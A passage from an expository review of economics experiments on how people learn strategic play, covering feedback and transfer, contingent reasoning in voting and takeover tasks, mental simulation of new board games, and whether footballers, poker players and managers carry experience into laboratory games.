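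Fictitious play as Brown first described it, as a thinking process, would produce a gradual fall of this kind. A player imagines a round with an average of 50, replies with 33, adds 33 to her imaginary record and replies to the new average. Her choices would be 33, 28, 25 and so on, reaching 17 in the tenth round. If she instead took a full step of reasoning every round, replying only to her previous choice, she would be below 1 by then.

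A lower number may not mean that a player understands the game better. Weber's players knew that the others were also playing ten times, so some may have lowered their choices because they expected the others to think harder. An experimenter could rule this out by having people guess a fraction of the average of the numbers an earlier group had chosen.

### Carrying the lesson to a new game

Psychologists distinguish shallow learning, which is tied to one task, from *meaningful learning*, which people can apply elsewhere. *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback* (Rick and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments on whether people learn iterated elimination of dominated strategies when they see no results. They did, and they also used it in new games with a similar strategic structure. People who saw results in the first games typically did not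 transfer what they had learned.

Asking players to explain their choices had much the same effect as hiding the results, and one could substitute for the other. Psychologists use this method to make people deliberate, so Rick and Weber take the similarity as a sign that withholding results makes people think more deeply. A plausible reason is that players who see which action won can repeat it without learning anything they can use when the actions change, while players without results have only the payoffs to think about.

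Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe (2015), in *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games*, found the same effect in a task with no other players. In each of 60 rounds, 360 students in Japan chose which of two committees of fictitious members to join. Each committee divided 120 points. In one problem, a decision needed nine votes and the student always had one vote. The other members had 3, 5 and 6 votes in the first committee and 2, 6 and 6 in the second.

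The computer picked at random one of the coalitions that had at least nine votes but would fall short if any member left, and split the points equally among its members. The first committee has three such coalitions, 3 + 6, 5 + 6 and 1 + 3 + 5. The student belongs only to the last, so she earns 40 points a third of the time, or 13.3 on average. The second committee also has three, 6 + 6 and 1 + 2 + 6 with either of the six-vote members. She belongs to two of them, so she earns 26.7 on average.

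The students weren't told this rule, only that the payoffs followed a theory of how committees decide. Some saw no payoffs until the end, others saw their own after each round, and the rest saw those of all four members. After 40 rounds of one problem, they switched to another. Most newcomers chose the better committee right away in the two easier problems but chose the worse one in the two harder problems.

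The table shows how many of 30 students made the right first choice in each of the harder problems, with and without 40 earlier rounds of an easier problem.

| Payoffs shown | Six votes needed, newcomers | Six votes needed, experienced | Nine votes needed, newcomers | Nine votes needed, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Own | 13 | 8 | 5 | 16 |
| All members' | 9 | 10 | 9 | 15 |

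After experience, students who saw no payoffs did far better in both problems. Those who saw payoffs improved in only one, and their advantage over newcomers across the first five rounds combined was not significant in either. Everyone had the same time limits, so extra thinking time can't explain this.

The students who saw no payoffs don't seem to have carried a superficial rule over to the harder problems. In the easier problems, many avoided the committee with two large voters who could win together without the others. That rule doesn't help in the harder problems, where both committees contain such a pair. When the harder problems came first, these students also learned within them, choosing the better committee more often by the end of the 40 rounds.

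The evidence that payoffs prevent transfer is weaker than the evidence that people can transfer a lesson without them. The claim that payoffs prevent transfer depends mainly on the problem that required six votes, because the three experienced groups did not differ significantly when nine votes were needed (p = 0.24). Experience also helped only when students moved from an easier problem to a harder one. Students who moved from a harder problem to an easier one did no better than newcomers, and in one case did clearly worse, with 48 of 90 choosing correctly at first, compared with 67 newcomers.

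Starting with an easier problem may help because it makes a principle easier to see. Guerci and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2010) on a race in which two players take turns putting one or two coins into a hat, and whoever adds the 21st coin wins. A player who leaves a multiple of three coins in the hat can do so again on every later turn and win. People who had first raced to 6 played the race to 21 perfectly more often than people who began with 21. In the race to 6, a player only has to notice that leaving three coins wins. These players could see who won, so seeing results doesn't always hinder insight.

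Reflection doesn't change play in every game. In a *public goods game*, each player decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Each player earns most by paying in nothing. According to Guerci and colleagues, Neugebauer and colleagues (2009) found that people did not learn to pay in nothing without feedback. One possible reason is that many people are willing to contribute if others do, so their contributions aren't mistakes in reasoning. Thinking longer wouldn't give them a reason to stop, but seeing others contribute little would.

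### What players learn when they do see results

Other experiments find that feedback can deepen understanding. Marchiori, Di Guida and Polonio (2021), in *Plasticity of strategic sophistication in interactive decision-making*, tracked people's eye movements while they played games with three actions each. Some people practised on games they could solve by finding a dominant action, and others on games that required iterated elimination. With full feedback, equilibrium choices became more common in both groups. But most players looked at the payoffs as equilibrium reasoning requires, including the other player's payoffs, only after practising on games that required iterated elimination.

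A player with a dominant action can find it from her own payoffs, so she can do well without ever looking at her partner's. In a game that requires iterated elimination, a player who ignores her partner makes mistakes that she can see in her results. Even in these games, some players seemed to use the feedback to devise a simple rule of thumb instead of reasoning about their partner.

Di Guida and colleagues studied such rules in an experiment with 827 people in the United Kingdom. The two games below illustrate the idea. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff. The row player faces a program designed to earn as much as possible.

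| | Program plays Left | Program plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Game 1, Top** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| **Game 1, Bottom** | 4, 2 | 2, 4 |
| **Game 2, Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Game 2, Bottom** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |

Right is the program's dominant action in both games, so the row player should choose Top in both. In game 1, a player who aims for the outcome with good, equal payoffs (3 for each player) also chooses Top, so her approach seems right every time. In game 2, the same approach leads her to choose Bottom, and she earns 1 instead of 2.

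The experiment used larger games and five such rules. People played 14 games without feedback, 14 with feedback, and 14 more without. During the middle stage, the rule and the equilibrium agreed for some people and conflicted for others. Overall, equilibrium choices rose by 16 percentage points from the first stage to the last. Among people who had practised on games where the good, equal outcome was also the equilibrium, these choices rose by 20 points in games of that kind but by only 5 points in games where the two conflicted. Many players had learned the rule rather than the reasoning. People who practised on games where the rule and the equilibrium conflicted came to rely less on the rules.

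Everyone in this experiment saw results in the middle stage, so some of the 16 points may come from repetition alone, as in Weber's guessing game.

These findings are easier to reconcile with Rick and Weber's if one considers whether a result lets players skip the reasoning. When people repeat one game, they can learn the answer from a result without working it out. But they can't reuse that answer if the payoffs change from game to game and easy rules fail, and a bad result then prompts them to look for what they missed.

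### Reasoning about an event that has not happened

People fail to solve some problems even when they have everything they need to solve them. Suppose a jar contains seven red balls and three blue ones, and a computer draws one. Two computerised voters see the ball. If it is red, both vote red. If it is blue, each votes red or blue with equal probability. A person who hasn't seen the ball casts the third vote and earns money if the majority names the right colour.

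She should always vote blue, even though red is more likely. Her vote matters only if the other two disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. If she always votes blue, the majority is right 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent if she always votes red.

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, gave people a task of this kind. When people had to vote without seeing the other votes, between 50 and 80 per cent of them, depending on the feedback they received, failed to reason as if their vote were decisive and chose wrongly. Experience and hints did not eliminate the mistake. When people voted last and could see that the other two had disagreed, they generally worked out what this meant, but they did not think to draw the same inference when they had to imagine the disagreement.

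The same difficulty appears in a takeover problem. A company's value to its owner is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, and the company is worth 50% more to a buyer. The buyer, who doesn't know the value, names a price, and the owner sells if the price is at least the value. If the owner accepts a bid of 60, the company is worth 30 to the owner on average and 45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses 15 on average. The buyer loses a quarter of any accepted bid on average, so the best bid is zero. A bid of 60 looks attractive because the average company is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer. People often bid far more than zero, which is a form of the *winner's curse*, the tendency to win mainly when the prize is worth less than it seemed.

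Buyers could bid too much because they misjudge how owners behave. Charness and Levin (2009) tested this in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* by replacing the owner with a mechanical rule. People still bid too much. Charness and Levin concluded that people do so because they find it hard to reason about what a future event, here the acceptance of the bid, would imply.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, asked how much of the difficulty comes from uncertainty itself. Suppose a company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. A bid of 20 buys the company only if it is worth 20 and earns 5 on average, while a bid of 120 always buys it and loses 15 on average. Now suppose there are two companies, one of each value, and the buyer must offer both owners the same price. Offering 20 earns 10, while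 offering 120 loses 90 on one company and gains 60 on the other, for a total loss of 30. These payoffs are double the earlier averages, but nothing is uncertain. People chose the best price more often in this version, although they still had to consider each company in turn. This suggests that people find it easier to work through several cases when all of them are real than when only one will turn out to be.

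In an auction with real rivals, misjudging other people can still add to the problem. Koch and Penczynski changed a common-value auction so that bidders no longer had to consider what winning would imply, and separately had people bid against computers whose strategy they knew. Each change reduced overbidding by a similar amount, and combining them reduced it most.

### Playing a new game in one's head

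People are much better at imagining how a whole game might go. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. The games resembled noughts and crosses but with different boards and rules. In some, a player who completed a line lost.

In one study, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated the chance of a draw and the first player's chance of winning if there was no draw. Collins and colleagues compared these estimates with those of a model that plays a few quick games against itself. The model looks only one move ahead, favours moves that bring it closer to its goal or block its opponent, and chooses with some randomness. If the first player wins four of six simulated games, loses one and draws one, the game's value to the first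 player is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5.

The table shows how much of the variation across games in people's average estimates each model explained. Because people differ, no model could explain more than about 82 per cent.

| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Few quick games, one move ahead | 81% |
| Deeper search, as an expert might do | 65% |
| Extensive search by sampling many lines of play | 60% |
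| One move ahead, without randomness | 53% |
| Random moves | 47% |

The model matched the spread of people's answers best when it played about six games. With so few games, chance alone would lead two people who think in the same way to different conclusions, one imagining four wins and the other two. Although the simulations are shallow, people's estimates were fairly accurate. Collins and colleagues could work out the result of perfect play for 78 games, and in those games that result explained 62 per cent of the variation in people's estimates. The model also generally matched the moves people made when they first played a game and the moves that onlookers expected.

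These people seem to have taken a general way of playing from familiar games and used it to generate imaginary examples of an unfamiliar one. The strategy of extending one's own line and blocking the opponent's applies across the whole family of games, and most people know it from noughts and crosses. The studies show what people can work out at first sight, but they don't test whether further simulation improves their play.

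### Why some imagined cases teach and others don't

The people who judged board games and Esponda and Vespa's voters both had to imagine events, but in different orders. Someone who simulates a board game starts at the empty board and imagines one plausible move after another. The voter must start with a split vote and reason backwards to what must have caused it. If she simulates forwards instead, she mostly imagines red balls and two red votes. Her own vote makes no difference in those cases, but simulating them doesn't show her that she should ignore them.

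The same distinction explains why people can learn from foregone payoffs, which they weight about half as much as real ones, yet fail in the voting task. After a round of the stag hunt, a player knows what her partner did, so she only has to imagine a different action of her own. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory lets people store hypothetical cases alongside real ones, but it doesn't specify which hypothetical cases they will think of. The voting and takeover experiments suggest that people readily think of cases that differ slightly from something they have seen, but seldom of cases defined by a condition.

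A player who goes over a problem repeatedly may take one more step of reasoning each time without imagining any particular event. In the guessing game and the games solved by elimination, each step follows from the last, and she needs to know only the payoffs. There is good evidence that such repetition improves play, though usually by less than when players see results. Because people can learn without feedback, those who played without results in the study of 78 games may have changed how they played during the study.

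The evidence suggests that people choose better in the game they are playing when they observe cases than when they only reason about them. Players who see results get closer to equilibrium in the guessing game, and people who see a split vote understand it, while most who have to imagine one do not. There is weaker evidence that people are better at applying a lesson to a new game when they have reasoned without seeing results. This evidence comes mainly from Rick and Weber's three experiments and two of the four committee problems. The eye-tracking study shows that seeing results can also teach people to reason when shortcuts do badly in the practice games.

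## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Laboratory players mostly learn from events that an experimenter arranged within the previous hour. But they also bring years of experience of competing, bidding and negotiating. If people learn from similar events, some of that experience should affect how they play an unfamiliar game. Economists have looked for this effect by giving abstract games to people whose work is strategic. They have also fitted models of similarity and memory to naturally occurring market data.

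### Footballers and the penalty kick

In a penalty kick, the kicker shoots left or right, and the goalkeeper usually has to choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. Suppose the kicker scores with these probabilities.

| Kicker's choice | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 50% | 90% |
| **Right** | 90% | 70% |

In the only equilibrium, both players go left one third of the time and the kicker scores 77 per cent of the time. A kicker who went left half the time would score only 70 per cent against a keeper who noticed and always dived left. In constant-sum games like this one, game theorists call equilibrium play *minimax*. It requires players to choose each side in the right proportion and to make each choice unpredictable from their past choices.

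Laboratory subjects usually deviate substantially from minimax play, but professional footballers seem to follow it in real matches. In *Professionals play minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) found that players taking or facing penalty kicks succeeded equally often with each side they chose, and that their choices showed no pattern over time.

Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, tested whether footballers could do the same in a laboratory. Their subjects were students and players from Spain's top two divisions. One game had two actions, with payoffs taken from the success rates of real penalties. The other was a card game, devised by the game theorist Barry O'Neill, that was new to all the subjects. Each player holds four cards, one of them special. One player wins if both play the special card or if they play two different ordinary cards, and the other wins otherwise.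 In equilibrium, each player plays the special card 40 per cent of the time and each ordinary card 20 per cent of the time.

The professionals played very close to equilibrium in both games. In the card game, they chose the four cards 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent of the time overall. The students did worse, although Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, notes that their average proportions were also fairly close to equilibrium and that they differed mainly in that their choices followed patterns. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the professionals had transferred a skill from the pitch to an unfamiliar task.

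### A second attempt

Levitt, List and Reiley (2010), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, used the same card game and a similar two-action game with other groups. These included poker players from the 2006 World Series of Poker, 11 of whom had won a major title, and footballers from three American professional clubs.

| Group | Two-action game | Card game | Pay per win |
|---|---|---|---|
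| Students | 22 | 24 | $0.25 |
| Poker players | 44 | 52 | $1 |
| Footballers | none | 32 | $1 |

In the two-action game, players following minimax would choose red 67 per cent of the time. Students chose it 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent. A test that would wrongly reject minimax for 5 per cent of players who followed it perfectly rejected it for more than half of each group. In the card game, the test rejected minimax for 20 to 45 per cent of players, depending on group and role, compared with about 5 per cent of the Spanish footballers. The American footballers' overall proportions were further from equilibrium than those of the students or the poker players.

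A player who expects a careless opponent has good reason to depart from minimax, so Levitt and colleagues also had 34 poker players face a computer. For 21 of them, the computer started at minimax and then exploited any pattern it found. The instructions warned them of this, but they still didn't play minimax. They won 49.6 per cent of rounds in one game and 48.5 per cent in the other, when perfect play would have won 50 per cent. At a dollar a win over 150 rounds, their mistakes cost them about $0.60 and $2.25, so they had little financial reason to change.

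The footballers' answers to a questionnaire suggest that they did not see the card game's resemblance to penalties. The experimenters asked 12 of them whether the game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalties. They asked 20 about penalties directly, and 5 saw a clear likeness, 9 thought the two somewhat comparable, and the other 6 saw no likeness or had thought of it only when asked. Many also had little relevant experience to transfer, since few professionals ever take penalties in matches. When asked about their strategy for penalties, 44 per cent said they always did the same thing, such as kicking left.

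### What remains in dispute

The Spanish result may be weaker than it looked. Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the data and found that professionals who played a card too often in one half of the experiment tended to play it too rarely in the other. A player who chooses the special card 46 times in the first hundred rounds and 34 times in the second averages exactly 40 per cent, but an alert opponent could have exploited either half. The professionals' totals were also more similar than chance would produce. If a player has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the special card in every round, the total over 200 rounds will miss 40 per cent by more than 3.5 percentage points about a third of the time. In these respects the students came closer to minimax than the professionals.

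Players who correct their totals in this way are not randomising, but they still need to know what total to aim for. Nobody has explained how people who had never seen the card game came so close to 40 per cent. Fréchette considers this an open question for the other groups too, because their averages were also fairly close to it.

The two experiments also differed in ways that could matter. The American footballers played 75 rounds in each role instead of 200 in one, and knew the number in advance. They played teammates in their own locker rooms, without screens to hide their cards. Levitt and colleagues say they do not know which difference, if any, explains the gap. Experience at the top level probably does not explain it, since the Spanish students who played in an amateur league did at least as well as the professionals.

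Fréchette suspects that the laboratory task is harder than taking penalties in matches. Footballers never face the same opponent for a long, uninterrupted series of penalties, so matches provide little evidence of whether they could stay unpredictable for 75 rounds in a row. If Fréchette is right, the footballers may have had no such skill to transfer to the laboratory.

Economists have had a similar dispute about chess players, who are used to reasoning backwards from the end of a game. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing raises the total payoff, but a player who continues loses a little if the other then stops. Backward reasoning implies that the first player should stop at once. Fréchette reports that every grandmaster who moved first stopped at once in a 2009 experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij, but none did in a 2011 experiment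 by Levitt and colleagues. The 2011 players also played a race to 100, which a player can win by reasoning backwards. About 60 per cent played it correctly, and none of them stopped at the first move of the centipede game. These players could evidently reason backwards, so they may have continued because they expected their opponents to continue too.

### Managers, planners and wool buyers

Under central planning, a factory that produced more could expect a tougher target, so productive factories had a reason to look less productive. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, studied it with a game played in China by textile industry managers in 12 sessions and students in 10. A firm knows its own productivity and chooses an output. A planner sees only the output and then sets an easy or a tough contract.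 In equilibrium, productive firms hide their productivity by producing the same low output as unproductive ones. Participants played 36 games and swapped roles every six.

At first, most firms chose the output that would have been best if planners had not reacted to it. Productive firms gradually learned to produce less, though in the last 12 games many still produced enough to reveal that they were productive. Paying students five times as much made them play strategically sooner, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

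The managers played more strategically when the instructions described planners and firms than when they used neutral terms, while the students playing as firms behaved much the same with either wording. Managers seem to have drawn on their experience when the wording reminded them of it, which fits the American footballers' failure to think of penalties. In Cooper and Kagel's signalling games, meaningful wording helped students too, perhaps because a student can picture a firm keeping out a rival more easily than a factory hiding its capacity from a planner.

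Experience can also mislead. Fréchette describes a 1985 experiment by Burns in which nine professional wool buyers and nine students bid in auctions for identical goods. The price fell sharply during each auction, but seven of the nine buyers said afterwards that they had not noticed. In the wool market, price differences within a day may reflect differences in quality, so the buyers had learned to ignore them. The buyers bid too high, and the students made much more money. But the incentives were unusual, because the students were preparing for a graded essay while the buyers competed only to be named best trader.

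### Past cases in market data

The next two studies are about choices people make in markets, where no one faces a known opponent. They provide evidence about how people use past cases in general, but only indirect evidence about games.

*Rule-Based and Case-Based Reasoning in Housing Prices* (Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman, 2007) compares two ways of predicting a home's price. The rule-based method uses one equation for all homes, relating price to features such as size. The case-based method averages the prices of past homes, weighted by their similarity to the present one, much like the averaged version of the case-based formula.

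Linear regression and similarity-weighted averaging can give quite different estimates. Suppose three flats of 40, 62 and 100 square metres recently rented for 700, 1,200 and 1,300 a month. A straight line fitted to these rents gives about 1,000 for a flat of 60 square metres. An average that puts 90 per cent of the weight on the 62-square-metre flat, because it is closest in size, and 5 per cent on each of the others gives 1,180.

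Gayer and colleagues expected similar cases to explain rents relatively better and rules to explain sale prices relatively better, and their data supported this. A plausible reason is that buyers care about what later buyers will pay, and a simple rule is easier for a whole market to share, while a tenant only needs to know whether the rent is reasonable compared with similar flats.

A better fit doesn't show that tenants and landlords were thinking of particular flats. Averaging over neighbouring cases is also a standard statistical method for estimating irregular relationships, so if rents depend on location in a complicated way, it will predict them well however people reason. Bleichrodt and colleagues add that studies of this kind, including the rent study, assume a particular distance formula, which can distort the estimated weights if people judge similarity in some other way.

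Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, studied whether people who have lived through poor stock returns avoid shares. Using American household surveys from 1960 to 2007, they calculated a weighted average of the stock returns during each person's lifetime. People with lower averages were less willing to take financial risks, less likely to own shares, and expected lower returns in future. Those who did own shares held a smaller part of their savings in them. Returns in recent years had more influence, especially on the young.

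Suppose people average the returns they have lived through, with weights that fall linearly from the most recent year to zero at birth. Last year's return then makes up 6.7 per cent of a 30-year-old's average but only 3.3 per cent of a 60-year-old's, so a crash last year lowers the younger person's average by twice as much.

Malmendier and Nagel compared people of different ages in the same year, so the state of the economy that year can't explain the differences between them. People who had lived through the returns of the 1930s responded to them more than others did, although anyone could look them up. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory allows people to learn from cases they have only heard about, and this result suggests that such cases carry less weight than those people lived through. But the study weights years by how long ago they were, not by how closely they resembled the present, so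 it provides little evidence about similarity.

### Causes that field data cannot separate

In all this work, researchers have to guess which past events people had in mind. Levitt and colleagues asked their footballers, and Burns's finding about the wool buyers also came from interviews. Housing records don't include this information. An investor who avoids shares may remember a crash, have heard about it from her parents, or dislike risk.

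People also choose their professions, and clubs and firms choose them. If footballers are unusually unpredictable, football may have taught them to be, or unpredictable people may do better at football. The same problem arises whenever groups create their own history. Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, measured this problem with a seven-person stag hunt. Stag paid $5 if most of the group chose it and $1 otherwise, while hare always paid $3. After two rounds, one player dropped out and the rest split into two groups of three. All six small groups that had seen a majority for stag went on to coordinate on stag, and all six that had seen a majority for hare coordinated on hare, so from these groups alone history would appear to determine the outcome completely.

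In other sessions, four computer players determined the majority by making the same random choice in both rounds, and then left. All nine groups with a history of stag still coordinated on stag, but only 3 of the 10 with a history of hare stayed with hare. The effect of history was therefore 30 percentage points instead of 100. One reason for the difference is that cautious people tend to choose hare both early and late. Players who opened with hare were more risk-averse in a separate task.

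However, the comparison probably exaggerates the error. A player can learn about the people she will keep playing with from a majority made up of people, but not from one decided by computers that have left. Some of the missing 70 points may therefore reflect ordinary learning about others. The 30-point effect is also uncertain (p = 0.08) because it comes from only the 19 groups that began with computer players.

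A further difficulty is that people may adapt their environment to their mistakes. According to Fréchette, experienced bidders from the construction industry fell for the winner's curse as badly as students in a laboratory auction, although they ran successful businesses. Later interviews showed that the industry had developed ways of limiting the damage. A researcher who saw only their profits would have concluded that they had learned to bid correctly. Housing data present a similar problem, because a landlord who ignores the rents of ten years ago may have forgotten them or may know that the neighbourhood has changed.

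List (2026), in *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, argues that economists who relied only on naturally occurring data could not avoid all these identification problems. Experimenters can randomly assign experiences to players and know exactly what each player saw. But they lose the cues that people rely on at work, years of practice, and stakes that matter to a professional. Experiments with professionals are also hard to repeat because professionals are expensive and difficult to recruit.

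Cooper and colleagues held the game fixed, varied its wording, and compared students with managers who had experience of the problem. This showed that the wording affected managers more than students. But the researchers could not choose who became a manager, so the difference may reflect age or temperament as well as experience of planning.
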